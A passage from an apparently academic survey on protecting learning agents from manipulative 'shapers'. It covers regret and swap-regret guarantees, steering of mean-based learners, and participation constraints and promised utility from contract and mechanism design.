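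Natural preferences, the ones a person would have had without the shaper's influence, fit best with a baseline in which influence never began. The same counterfactual then supplies both the uninfluenced payoff and the preferences used to judge it. The drawbacks are that someone has to estimate those preferences as well as the payoff, and that a shaper gets no credit for improving a person's preferences more than they would have improved anyway. For example, a tutor who taught a bored student to love mathematics would be judged by the preferences the student would have had if still bored.

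One could instead require the learner to be no worse off by any of the preferences it might come to have. Carroll and colleagues define such a rule and call it *unambiguous desirability*. If $\theta$ stands for one possible set of preferences and $EU_\theta$ for expected payoff judged by them, a policy $\pi$ has to satisfy

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\geq\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta,$$

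where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. This is a payoff floor with one constraint for each version of the person, and it spares the designer from deciding which version has authority. It still allows influence that every version would welcome. But the more the versions disagree, the less it permits. The original Bob objects to every exposure, so in his case the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

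## Checking what the learner's own algorithm guarantees

Some learning rules come with a proof of how badly they can do against any opponent, so a learner may have some protection even before anyone constrains the shaper. For a no-regret learner, the limit on regret implies a minimum payoff. The naive learners in the shaping experiments had no such proof, and two shapers pushed them below the minimum payoff they could have guaranteed themselves.

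### The floor that low regret provides

Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the moves of the shaper and the learner in round $t$, let $u$ be the learner's payoff, and let $R_T$ be its total regret after $T$ rounds. By the definition of regret,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,b_t) \;=\; \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,b) \;-\; R_T .$$

Suppose the shaper's moves occurred with frequencies $\alpha$. A learner that always played $b$ would then have averaged $u(\alpha,b)$. The best fixed action averages at least $\min_\alpha \max_b u(\alpha,b)$, which is what it would earn if the shaper had chosen the worst possible frequencies. By the minimax theorem, this number equals the learner's guaranteed minimum $v$ when the learner may randomise. Dividing by $T$ gives

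$$\text{learner's average payoff} \;\geq\; v - \frac{R_T}{T},$$

and the last term vanishes over time for a no-regret learner.

A similar bound holds if the learner has an exit action, meaning one that yields at least $e$ per round whatever the shaper does. Playing it in all $T$ rounds would have yielded at least $eT$, so the learner averages at least $e - R_T/T$ per round. In the previous section's contract problem, making no effort is an exit action with $e = 0$, and the free-fall contract leaves the learner with almost exactly that payoff. The bound requires that the exit action remain available with the same guaranteed payoff and that the learning rule include it among the actions it compares.

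The floor can take a long time to become useful. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs between 0 and 4, $v$ is 1. After 100 rounds, the length of one ShapeLLM trial, the bound Hartline gives for exponential weights allows an average shortfall of 0.67 points per round, so it guarantees only 0.33 points per round. The allowed shortfall falls to 0.1 after about 4,400 rounds.

The guarantee also depends on the learner being unpredictable. Hartline proves that no deterministic learning rule has vanishing regret against every opponent, because an opponent that can predict the next action can make that action yield zero payoff. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* points out that an optimiser that simulates a deterministic learner wins every round of matching pennies. A shaper with a copy of the learner's code therefore must not also have access to its random numbers.

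The same paper explains that no learner with a limited budget can guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves. Suppose a learner can afford to act in half the rounds, and the first half offers only small payoffs. It might spend its budget on these and have nothing left if payoffs rise, or save its budget and find that payoffs fall to zero.

No learning rule can guarantee the learner more than $v$ in the long run, because the shaper could play its actions in every round with the frequencies that are worst for the learner. Any higher guarantee requires restricting the shaper.

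### Why low regret is not enough

As the first section explained, a learner with no regret can still fall below the floor, because regret holds the shaper's moves fixed. *Policy regret* comes closer because it takes reactions into account. In the definition used by Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, the learner's payoff in round $t$ is $u_t(b_1,\dots,b_t)$. It can depend on all the learner's earlier moves, because the other player may have reacted to them. Policy regret is then

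$$P_T \;=\; \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(b,\dots,b) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(b_1,\dots,b_t).$$

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing $b$ from the start, with the other player reacting to that.

No learner can keep both policy regret and ordinary regret low against tit-for-tat. Always cooperating earns 3 points per round and always defecting earns about 1, so a learner that always defects has a policy regret of about 2 per round. It has no ordinary regret, because defecting earns one more point than cooperating against each of tit-for-tat's actual moves. For the same reason, a learner that always cooperates has an ordinary regret of 1 per round, though it has no policy regret. Ordinary regret per round equals the share of rounds in which the learner cooperates, so keeping it low means almost never cooperating. Tit-for-tat then defects too, so policy regret is high. Arora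 and colleagues prove that other opponents with short memories create the same conflict.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use a prisoner's dilemma to argue for policy regret. Two learners that minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate and get 0.6 each, and their regret is low under a version of policy regret that lets the comparison strategy respond to past moves.

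Low policy regret still does not guarantee the floor. Policy regret compares the learner's payoff with what it could have earned by behaving differently, allowing for the shaper's reaction. The floor is what the learner would have earned if the shaper had behaved differently and the learner had reacted. Against a shaper that always defects, a learner that also defects has no policy regret, but it is still 2 points per round below a tit-for-tat baseline. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) describes an extreme case in which the opponent always answers the learner's current policy with the worst reply for the learner. Minimising policy regret then means finding the policy with the best worst-case payoff, which again secures only the guaranteed minimum. Low policy regret would deliver the floor only if some policy open to the learner earned at least the uninfluenced payoff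 after the shaper reacted to it.

Keeping policy regret low also requires the opponent's memory to be limited. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes that the opponent's policy in each episode is a fixed function of the learner's last $m$ policies. The learner can then use one policy for $m$ episodes to find out how the opponent would respond if the learner always used that policy. An opponent with unlimited memory could use the learner's first move to decide whether to reward the learner for the rest of the game, so a learner that chose the wrong first move could never recover.

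Liu and colleagues prove that some forgetting is necessary for their version of policy regret. Neither the opponents nor the comparison strategy can have perfect recall, and the comparison strategy can change only slowly. They also assume that the influence of past rounds fades exponentially, because a player that remembers only the last few rounds can still store older information in its own recent moves. This assumption would be risky for a shaper like the one in ShapeLLM, whose input included a count of all the moves so far in the trial.

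Arora and colleagues show that two ordinary learners both have low policy regret if both use *stable* no-regret algorithms, such as exponential weights, whose choices barely depend on the last few rounds. Standard regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, which is nearly accurate for a stable opponent because it would have made almost the same moves anyway. A shaper that reacts in order to teach the learner something is not stable in this sense, so the result does not cover it.

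### How far a shaper can steer a mean-based learner

Researchers usually compare a shaper's gain from steering to its *Stackelberg value*. This is the most the shaper could earn by openly committing to fixed frequencies of moves if the learner then chose its best reply. It corresponds to the "best static terms" of the previous section, without rules that react to the learner. Deng and colleagues prove that a shaper can earn approximately this much against any no-regret learner, but whether it can earn more depends on the learner.

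They give a game in which it can. The table shows a version of it, with the shaper's payoff first in each cell.

| Shaper's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper's Stackelberg value is 0. If the shaper commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Middle and the shaper gets −2. If the shaper commits to Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average, however the learner replies.

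Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest past total, which is a simple approximation of a mean-based learner.

1. The shaper plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner plays Left and collects 50 points, while the shaper gets nothing.
2. The shaper switches to Bottom. Left now loses a point per round, and after 50 rounds its total is back to 0.
3. The learner switches to Right, whose total has been 0 all along. The shaper earns 2 points in each of the remaining 450 rounds. Middle would now be the better reply, but its total was −500 when the shaper switched and only gets back to 0 at the end.

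The shaper averages 0.9 per round instead of 0. The learner's total is 0, the same as it would have earned under the shaper's best commitment, so this steering would pass a floor set at that amount. A shaper that exceeds its Stackelberg value has profited from how the learner learns, but not necessarily at the learner's expense.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) proves that in repeated auctions, a seller facing a mean-based buyer can collect nearly the full value of everything it sells. The seller offers bids that are very good for the buyer at first and very bad later. Suppose the item is always worth 1/2 to the buyer. If the seller gives it away for the first half of the rounds and charges 1 in the second half, the buyer gains 1/2 per round and then loses 1/2 per round. The buyer keeps buying because its past total stays positive until the end, by which point it has paid exactly what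 the items were worth to it.

A fixed price of 1/2 would do the same here, but not when the buyer's value varies and only the buyer knows it. Suppose the item is worth 1/2 to the buyer in 60% of rounds and 1 in the rest. The best fixed price is 1/2, which earns the seller 0.5 per round and leaves the buyer 0.2. By changing its terms over time, the seller can get arbitrarily close to 0.7. The automatic floor still holds, because the buyer does about as well as by staying out, but the buyer loses almost all of the 0.2 it would get at the fixed price.

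*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this to any number of mean-based buyers, even though the seller must also find out which buyer values the item most in each round. These auctions are impractical. Guruganesh and colleagues note that, even with a single buyer, the optimal one alternates between ordinary second-price auctions and enormous charges to the winner. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026), some simple no-regret bidding algorithms already protect buyers from a revenue-maximising seller, while games in general require a stronger property.

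### Swap regret and the cap on the shaper

That stronger property is low *swap regret*. Ordinary regret compares the learner's play with one fixed action throughout. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action the learner used:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\,u(a_t,\pi(b_t)) - u(a_t,b_t)\,\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ assigns a replacement to every action. In the 1,000-round example, the learner has no ordinary regret, because no fixed action would have earned more than 0. But it played Right only when the shaper was playing Bottom, and replacing Right with Middle in those 450 rounds would have gained it 450 points. Its swap regret is therefore 0.45 per round. A *no-swap-regret learner*, whose swap regret per round goes to zero, would have moved to Middle and spoiled the shaper's plan.

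Deng and colleagues prove that a shaper can earn at most about its Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. In the rounds where the learner played action $b$, the shaper's moves had some frequencies $\alpha_b$. Because the learner has no swap regret, $b$ is close to the best reply to $\alpha_b$. The shaper could therefore have earned about the same in those rounds by committing to $\alpha_b$, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same limit applies to the rounds for every other action, so it also applies to the shaper's average payoff over all rounds.

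This argument limits the shaper's gain, but it also constrains the learner's payoff when only one commitment gives the shaper its Stackelberg value. A shaper that earns this value must have played close to that commitment in nearly all rounds, so the learner must have received close to the payoff that commitment gives it. A no-swap-regret learner facing a purely self-interested shaper should therefore roughly meet a floor set at the best static terms. This inference fails if the shaper has several equally good commitments, as in the contract that could pay 1/3 or 2/3, or if the shaper will sacrifice its own payoff to hurt the learner.

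Ordinary no-regret learning is enough to cap the shaper's payoff in constant-sum games, where a minimum payoff for the learner sets a maximum for the shaper. It is also enough when the learner has only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret. In the ShapeLLM prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's Stackelberg value is 1, since the learner's best reply to any commitment is to defect. The shaper earned 3.96, so nearly all its gain came from the learner being far from no-regret.

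The cap can take effect slowly. Hartline gives a game whose Stackelberg value is 0, but where a shaper can earn $r/\epsilon$ per round from a learner with swap regret $r$, for $r$ up to $\epsilon$. The small amount the learner gains by replying correctly is $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 0.01$ and swap regret is 0.005, the shaper can earn 0.5 per round. Hartline also notes that games with private information or several stages need conditions stronger than low swap regret, so the result may not cover multi-step environments such as CoinGame.

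### A better algorithm can leave the learner worse off

A no-swap-regret learner also stops the shaper from steering it somewhere better. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the lost benefit can be substantial, using a family of contract problems with $n$ levels of effort. Level $i$ produces an expected reward of $2^i$ for the principal. They set the costs of effort so that inducing any level above the lowest earns the principal 1 after paying the learner, while the learner gets $(1+i)/2$. They then make level 2 slightly more rewarding, so the best static contract induces level 2 and gives the learner 1.5.

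A free-fall contract can give both sides far more than the best static contract. If $n = 256$ and the principal offers just enough to induce the highest level for about 94% of the rounds, then stops paying, the principal averages about 119 instead of 1, and the learner averages 2.5 instead of 1.5. A no-swap-regret learner would have received only the static 1.5. For large $n$, the principal's optimal dynamic contract gives each side at least as much as a free-fall contract built this way. It raises total welfare over the best static contract by a factor that grows in proportion to $n$, and the learner's payoff by a factor that grows with $\log n$.

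The doubling rewards make this an extreme case, and the principal takes nearly all the extra welfare. But the result still holds when the payoffs change slightly.

Their proof also suggests a simple way to check the floor in such problems. When pay is a share of the reward, a mean-based learner earns on average what it would have earned if the principal had offered the average share throughout. In the 256-level example, the average share is about 0.94, compared with 0.75 under the static contract, so the learner gains. In the earlier free-fall contract, the average share is 1/3, compared with the generous static share of 2/3, so the learner loses. So a principal facing a mean-based learner would meet a floor based on a static contract if its average share over the whole period were at least the static share.

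Hiding from the principal when the relationship will end also protects the learner. If the principal knows only that the number of rounds lies between $T$ and $\gamma T$, its guaranteed advantage over the best static contract shrinks towards zero as $\gamma$ grows. This also limits the gains the learner might have shared.

### Choosing a learning rule

No learning rule is best against every shaper, so it helps to know what payoffs a given guarantee allows. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) bounds these payoffs using *generalized equilibria*. Each is a set of long-run frequencies for each pair of moves that leaves neither player with regret of the kind it guards against. One player might guard against swap regret and the other against nothing. Each player's long-run average payoff lies between its lowest and highest payoffs among these equilibria,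 and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can calculate both.

If the shaper guards against no form of regret, the learner's lowest equilibrium payoff is its guaranteed minimum $v$, whether the learner has no regret or no swap regret. The shaper can play the frequencies that hold the learner to $v$, and the learner's best reply leaves it with no regret of either kind. Lowering swap regret therefore limits what the shaper can gain but does not raise the learner's worst-case payoff. Brown and colleagues also find games in which, against a no-swap-regret opponent, an ordinary no-regret algorithm never does worse than a no-swap-regret one and sometimes does better.

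In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) compare learning algorithms when the learner does not know what the shaper wants. One algorithm *dominates* another if the learner does at least as well with it against every self-interested shaper and substantially better against some. An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm dominates it. Every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal, while popular algorithms such as exponential weights are dominated in some games. However, the algorithm that dominates them is often not a no-swap-regret algorithm.

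To prove this, they describe each learning rule by its *menu*, the set of long-run frequencies of moves that a shaper could bring about against it. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and every no-regret algorithm's menu contains it. A larger no-regret menu is also Pareto-optimal if the extra outcomes are all better for the learner than its worst outcome on the no-swap-regret menu. They prove this for menus defined by finitely many linear constraints. A designer could therefore start with the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that benefit the learner, such as a profitable free-fall contract. The shaper would still choose from the menu, so the designer could not guarantee that it would pick one of the additions.

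### Several learners and limits on computation

Protection becomes harder when one shaper faces several learners. A learning rule is *non-manipulable* if, whatever the shaper's payoffs, the shaper gains nothing in the long run by changing its strategy over time. With one learner, the non-manipulable no-regret rules are exactly the no-swap-regret ones. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* shows that several learners can still be non-manipulable if they follow coordinated algorithms, even though low swap regret for each is not enough. They could act as a single learner by sharing secret random numbers, but competing sellers on a marketplace may not trust one another enough to do this, and regulation may restrict what they can share.

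In every round, the coordinated algorithms compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. No known method does this quickly in general. The paper proves that this difficulty is unavoidable, because an efficient way to make several no-regret learners jointly non-manipulable would also give an efficient way to find Nash equilibria.

A learner with a budget can still be non-manipulable, although it cannot have low regret against every sequence. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* gives an efficient algorithm that holds any shaper to roughly what it could earn by announcing its strategy in advance (its Stackelberg value). If the shaper also has a budget, it may announce one strategy for each of two phases. The learner also does nearly as well as its budget allows whenever the shaper's strategy stays fixed for a long stretch. Low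 regret over every interval is not enough to make a learner non-manipulable, since in one game with three actions per player, a shaper facing a learner with this property earns 1/2 per round instead of its Stackelberg value of 1/3.

Shapers face computational limits too, even when they know both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for playing against a mean-based learner can always find a plan that comes within a small fixed loss per round of the best one. Allowing the shaper to randomise does not help. In zero-sum games, however, playing the best reply to the learner's current strategy is close to optimal.

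This hardness gives the learner little protection. It concerns specially constructed games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and a principal can still compute the best free-fall contract efficiently. A shaper can also do harm without the best plan. M-FOS and ShapeLLM both found damaging strategies by trial and error.

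## Adapting participation constraints from economics

No learning rule can guarantee the learner more than its minimum, so a higher floor requires restricting the shaper. Economists impose a similar restriction when they design contracts and auctions, requiring that each party do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. This *participation constraint*, also called *individual rationality*, sets a payoff floor at the value of the party's outside option. Its versions differ in what the party knows when it compares the two options and in which periods the comparison covers.

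### What the party knows

Suppose an airline sells tickets to business travellers who don't yet know whether they will have a meeting to fly to. The flight will be worth an average of $700 to half of them and $300 to the rest.

An *ex ante* constraint applies before a traveller knows which group she belongs to. At a price of $500 she breaks even on average, so the price passes. An *interim* constraint applies once she knows her group but not whether the meeting will happen. At $500, travellers in the second group expect to lose $200, so that price fails, but $300 passes. An *ex post* constraint applies once everything is known. Even at $300, a traveller whose meeting falls through has paid for a useless seat, so the airline would have to offer refunds or wait to sell the ticket until she knows whether the meeting will happen.

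Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah (2016) use a similar flight example in *Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees* to argue for the ex post version. They note that European Union legislation from 2011 has much the same effect, because it gives online shoppers the right to return purchases for free.

For a learner, the unknowns include its starting policy and the random events of training. The floor defined earlier is ex ante because it averages over both. An interim floor would have to hold on average for each starting policy, and an ex post floor would have to hold in every run. The choice of version determines which learners the floor protects, which a later section discusses.

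### Which periods count

Let $x_s$ be the learner's payoff in period $s$ and $b_s$ its uninfluenced payoff in that period. The original floor compares only the totals over all $N$ periods. A *running-total floor* also makes the comparison after every period $t$:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s \;\geq\; \sum_{s=1}^{t} b_s .$$

A *remaining-payoff floor* looks forward from the start of every period:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{s=t}^{N} x_s\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{s=t}^{N} b_s\right],$$

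where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the expectation given what has happened so far.

These can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the baseline is 1 in each of three periods. One learner gets −1, −1 and 5, and another gets 5, −1 and −1. Both end with 3, the baseline total.

| Period | Baseline so far | (−1, −1, 5) so far | (5, −1, −1) so far | Baseline remaining | (−1, −1, 5) remaining | (5, −1, −1) remaining |
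|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | −1 |

The path (−1, −1, 5) is like teaching in which the learner loses at first and benefits later. It breaks the running-total floor in the first two periods but always meets the remaining-payoff floor. The path (5, −1, −1) is late exploitation. It meets every running-total floor but breaks the remaining-payoff floor from the second period on. The free-fall contract follows the same pattern when the baseline is 0.

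So the remaining-payoff floor permits teaching that initially lowers the learner's payoff and blocks late exploitation, but it relies on a forecast. In the first path, the learner is 4 points behind after two periods, and if the interaction stops there, it never receives the 5. A running-total floor protects the learner if the interaction ends early, and checking it doesn't require forecasting what the shaper will do.

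Requiring both floors is possible but restrictive. Let $D$ be the amount by which the learner's final total exceeds the baseline total, and let $A_t$ be its cumulative surplus through period $t$. If payoffs are certain, the surplus still to come is $D - A_t$, so both floors hold only if $A_t$ always stays between 0 and $D$. When $D = 0$, the learner must get exactly the baseline in every period. If the shaper leaves it one extra point overall, a path such as (2, 0, 2) becomes possible. A shaper that wants to shift the learner's payoffs between periods must therefore leave it some of the gain.

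The strictest version is a *per-period floor*, which requires $x_s \geq b_s$ in every period and rules out both of the original paths. Ashlagi and colleagues impose it with a baseline of zero. They note that most earlier work on dynamic mechanisms required only that the expected payoff from future rounds be non-negative.

A mixed version adds what the learner has already received to what it can still expect and compares the sum with the whole baseline total. Both paths in the table pass, because the sum is always 3. This version also corrects for luck, since the shaper has to make up the loss later if a random event leaves the learner behind.

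*Fair Allocation in Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2024) uses the mixed form in repeated auctions where the seller promises each of two groups a minimum share of the items. If each group is due at least a third of four items, the seller cannot give one group the first three, because the one item left would be less than the other group's share. But a promise about items is weaker than a promise about payoffs. In the paper's optimal auction, the seller pays the winning group a bonus but also charges every buyer an entry fee in each round, and in large auctions the fees offset the bonuses.

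### Promised utility as a running debt

A shaper that chose its behaviour separately for every possible history would have an enormous number of choices to make. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, simplified this problem for a principal who repeatedly employs an agent. They summarised the history with one number, the total utility the agent can still expect from the contract, which economists call *promised utility*. At each step the principal then decides only how much utility to deliver now and how much to promise for later.

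Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, study a firm and a worker who can each walk away at any time and trade labour at the going market wage. The firm is indifferent to risk, while the worker dislikes it and would prefer a steady wage. Parlatore Siritto (2011), in lecture slides on their model, writes the firm's problem as

$$f_s(U) \;=\; \max_{\omega,\,U'} \;\; w(s) - \omega + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_q(U'_q)\bigr]$$

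subject to

$$u(\omega) - u(w(s)) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[U'_q\bigr] = U, \qquad U'_q \geq 0, \qquad f_q(U'_q) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } q .$$

Here $s$ is the current state of the labour market, $w(s)$ is the market wage, $\omega$ is the wage the firm pays, $u$ is the worker's utility from pay, and $\beta$ is the discount factor. $U$ is the gain over the market that the firm has promised the worker, and $f_s(U)$ is the most the firm can gain while keeping that promise. For each possible next state $q$, the firm also chooses a new promise $U'_q$.

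The equation in the second line makes the firm keep its promise, either now or later. The worker's participation constraint, $U'_q \geq 0$, applies to the gain still to come in every possible next state. The last condition is the corresponding constraint for the firm.

Without discounting or uncertainty, the same accounting works for the three-period example. Let $V_t$ be what the shaper still owes the learner at the start of period $t$, and let $B_t$ be the baseline total from then on. Then

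$$V_{t+1} = V_t - x_t, \qquad V_{t+1} \geq B_{t+1}.$$

The shaper initially owes the learner a total of 3. On the path (−1, −1, 5), the amount owed rises to 4 after the first period and 5 after the second, above the required minimums of 2 and 1. On the path (5, −1, −1), it falls to −2 after the first period, below the required 2. To give the learner 5 in the first period and still owe it at least 2 afterwards, the shaper would have had to promise at least 7 at the start.

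In *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, Thomas and Worrall (2007) prove that wages rise only when the worker's constraint requires it, because the worker would otherwise quit, and fall only when the firm would otherwise end the contract. In their model, each state of the market has a range of acceptable wages, and the firm changes the wage only enough to bring it into the current range. Suppose the range is 8 to 10 in a slump and 11 to 13 in a boom. A worker on 9 gets a rise to 11 when a boom arrives, then a cut to 10 in the next slump.

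When a party can also shirk, good contracts tend to delay its reward. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) gives the example of a worker who can take the day's pay without doing the work. The employer can get more work today by promising higher pay later, since a worker caught shirking would lose it. If the worker's net payoff can never be negative, an efficient agreement can begin with a phase in which hours increase while pay just covers the cost of effort. In the final phase, the worker gets all the surplus. The first phase lasts longer when the employer has more bargaining power.

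### Stronger guarantees and their cost

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, show how a planner can give every participant a remaining-payoff guarantee after any history. The planner wants the greatest total benefit, but the participants have private information that changes over time. The mechanism pays each participant its *marginal contribution*, the difference between the best achievable total with it and without it:

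$$M_i = W - W_{-i}.$$

Suppose two firms compete each year for a single licence, and a payoff a year away counts for 90% as much as the same payoff today. The licence is worth 5 a year to the established firm. To the newcomer it is worth either 10 a year, with probability 0.4, or nothing, and the newcomer can find out which only by holding the licence for a year.

1. Without the newcomer, the established firm holds the licence forever, for a total of $5 / (1 - 0.9) = 50$.
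2. With the newcomer, the best plan is to let it try for a year. The expected total is $4 + 0.9 \times (0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 50) = 67$.
3. The newcomer's marginal contribution is therefore 17. The mechanism delivers this by charging it 5 for each year it holds the licence, which is what the established firm loses.

The newcomer expects to lose 1 in the first year, because it pays 5 for something worth 4 on average, but it still wants to take part because its expected payoff over all years is 17. In 60% of cases the licence turns out to be worthless to it, and it leaves with a loss of 5. Participation "after all histories" therefore means that the newcomer never expects to do better by leaving, though it can still end up worse off than if it had never joined.

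The mechanism resembles a payoff floor, but its counterfactual is what everyone else would gain without the participant, rather than what the learner would gain without the shaper's influence. It also needs a planner who cares about the total gain. Bergemann and Välimäki note that in a revenue-maximising contract, the served customer type that values the service least gets nothing beyond its outside option.

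Paying everyone their marginal contribution can also cost more than the interaction produces. Suppose a seller values an item at 6 and a buyer values it at 10. Trade creates a gain of 4, and neither could get it without the other, so each has a marginal contribution of 4. The mechanism therefore has to provide a total of 8, but the trade produces only 4. *Dynamic mechanism design* (2021) shows that this shortfall arises every period the two trade, and proposes participation fees to cover it.

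An ex post guarantee has a cost even when the seller can keep all the profit. In the airline example, suppose the flight is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $1,000 to each traveller. If the airline sells in advance, it can charge everyone $500. If it has to wait until travellers know their values, its best price is still $500, but only half of them buy, so it earns $250 per traveller. The travellers' average gain rises from $0 to $125, and the other $125 of the airline's lost revenue goes to nobody because some seats are unused.

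Linking one period to the next can recover some of this revenue. Ashlagi and colleagues give an example with two items. The first is worth between 1 and 100 to the buyer, and the chance that it is worth at least $p$ is $1/p$, so any price in this range earns 1 on average. The second has the same distribution with a much higher cap, which makes its average value 101. Selling the items separately earns 2 on average. The seller can instead let the buyer name a price $b$ for the first item and give it the second for free with probability $b/101$. Each dollar the buyer pays then buys a chance at the second item worth one dollar on average, so the buyer has no reason to understate the first item's value. The seller earns about 5.6 on average, and the buyer never pays more than an item is worth.

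*Bank-account mechanisms* make this linking systematic. Ashlagi and colleagues, who credit these mechanisms to Mirrokni and colleagues, describe a seller who keeps a single balance for each buyer. The price and the chance of getting the next item depend on the buyer's bid and this balance, and two further rules set how much each round adds to the balance or removes from it. A simple version earns at least a third of the most the seller could earn under the ex post constraint. Ashlagi and colleagues give another simple mechanism that earns at least half.

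The cost to the seller is much higher when it can't predict when the buyer will gain. *Prior-free Dynamic Mechanism Design With Limited Liability* (Braverman, Schneider and Weinberg, 2021) considers a seller that knows a buyer's total value $V$ for a stream of items but not when the value will arise. The seller could sell the whole stream in advance for $V$. But if the buyer can leave at any time and never pays more in a round than the value it gets in that round, the seller can guarantee itself only about $V/e$, or 37% of $V$.

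The mechanism starts by giving the buyer about 37% of each item for free. This share grows with the buyer's total payments and reaches 100% once those payments total $V/e$. The seller can't demand more at the start because all the value might come near the end. If values came from a stable distribution, the seller could require the buyer's average payment to stay close to its average value, and would collect nearly all of that value. Bank accounts also work well in that case, but they fail when the timing is unpredictable because what the seller owes can keep growing with the number of rounds.

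A shaper could keep a similar balance for a learner, adding to it when the learner beats the baseline and subtracting from it when the learner falls short. If the balance can never go below zero, this is a running-total floor. That floor would still let the shaper build up a surplus and then draw it down, as in (5, −1, −1). To prevent this, the shaper would need to track what it still owes the learner as well as what it has delivered.

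### When the weaker party cannot foresee or leave

The formal constraint carries over to learners, but the principal's reason for obeying it often does not. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the firm keeps its promises to the worker because the worker would otherwise quit. That threat works only if the worker can foresee what the contract will pay, knows what they could earn elsewhere and is able to leave. A learner may meet none of these conditions, in which case someone else has to enforce the constraint.

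A learner's lack of foresight can reverse the order of payoffs. A worker who looks ahead will accept low payoffs early in return for high ones later, so Ray's efficient agreements delay the worker's payoffs. A learner that responds to past payoffs would probably abandon an action that lost points in the first two periods, before the 5 arrived. A shaper therefore has more reason to reward the learner early and exploit it later, as happened in the free-fall contract and the ShapeLLM prisoner's dilemma. A foresighted worker could enforce a remaining-payoff constraint by threatening to quit, but this is the constraint that a learner is least able to enforce for itself.

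A learner gets some protection by judging offers against its past earnings. Bihary, Csóka and colleagues (2021), in *Self-respecting worker in the gig economy*, model a worker who accepts a job only if it is at least as good as a reference value based on the average of past wages. After a payment of 5, such a worker would refuse −1. But when the reference value is too high, the employer offers nothing until it falls to a threshold. Because past pay helps set the reference value, a shaper that can lower the learner's earnings can also weaken the constraint meant to protect it.

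The value of leaving is harder to determine than it seems, because it depends on what the learner has already learned. The 2007 version of Thomas and Worrall's constraint compares the contract with what the worker could get by quitting now, minus the cost of quitting. For a learner, the equivalent baseline is that the influence stops now. Worse habits lower the value of leaving, so the constraint becomes easier to meet as the learner picks them up.

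Even a real exit may protect a learner less than it seems to. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025), an agent who refuses once receives only her outside option from then on. The paper proves that, in the long run, participation requires only an ex ante constraint. The agent will accept bad rounds as long as the average is acceptable, because refusing one means losing all later good ones. An exit that the learner can use in any round without losing later offers is more useful, particularly to a no-regret learner, whose regret bound then guarantees it a payoff at least close to that of exiting.

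The learner must also learn to use the exit in time. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, train a principal that offers agents a share of what they produce, while the agents learn whether to accept. They warn that a principal that adapted too quickly would cut the share to zero before the agents learned to refuse, so they make the principal learn much more slowly than the agents. This works in an experiment where one team controls both learning rates, but a self-interested shaper would have little reason to slow down.

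An alternative is to restrict the principal's payments directly. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require that payments to the agent never be negative, which economists call *limited liability*. If there is a single agent and the principal can affect it only through these payments, an agent that responds optimally ends up no worse off than it would be without a contract, because it can still do whatever it would have done and earn at least as much.

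That argument fails for a learner that responds to the past. The principal in the free-fall contract never makes a negative payment, yet the learner still loses once the payments stop. Limited liability ensures that a good response exists, but the learner may not find it.

### Dividing the gain above the floor

A participation constraint sets the least the weaker party can receive, and a self-interested principal usually has no reason to offer more. In the 2007 overview, Thomas and Worrall describe a range of efficient contracts that differ in how much utility the firm promises the worker at the start. A firm with all the bargaining power would choose the lowest promise the worker would accept. Similarly, Ashlagi and colleagues find an optimal mechanism that leaves the buyer with exactly zero in every period except possibly the last.

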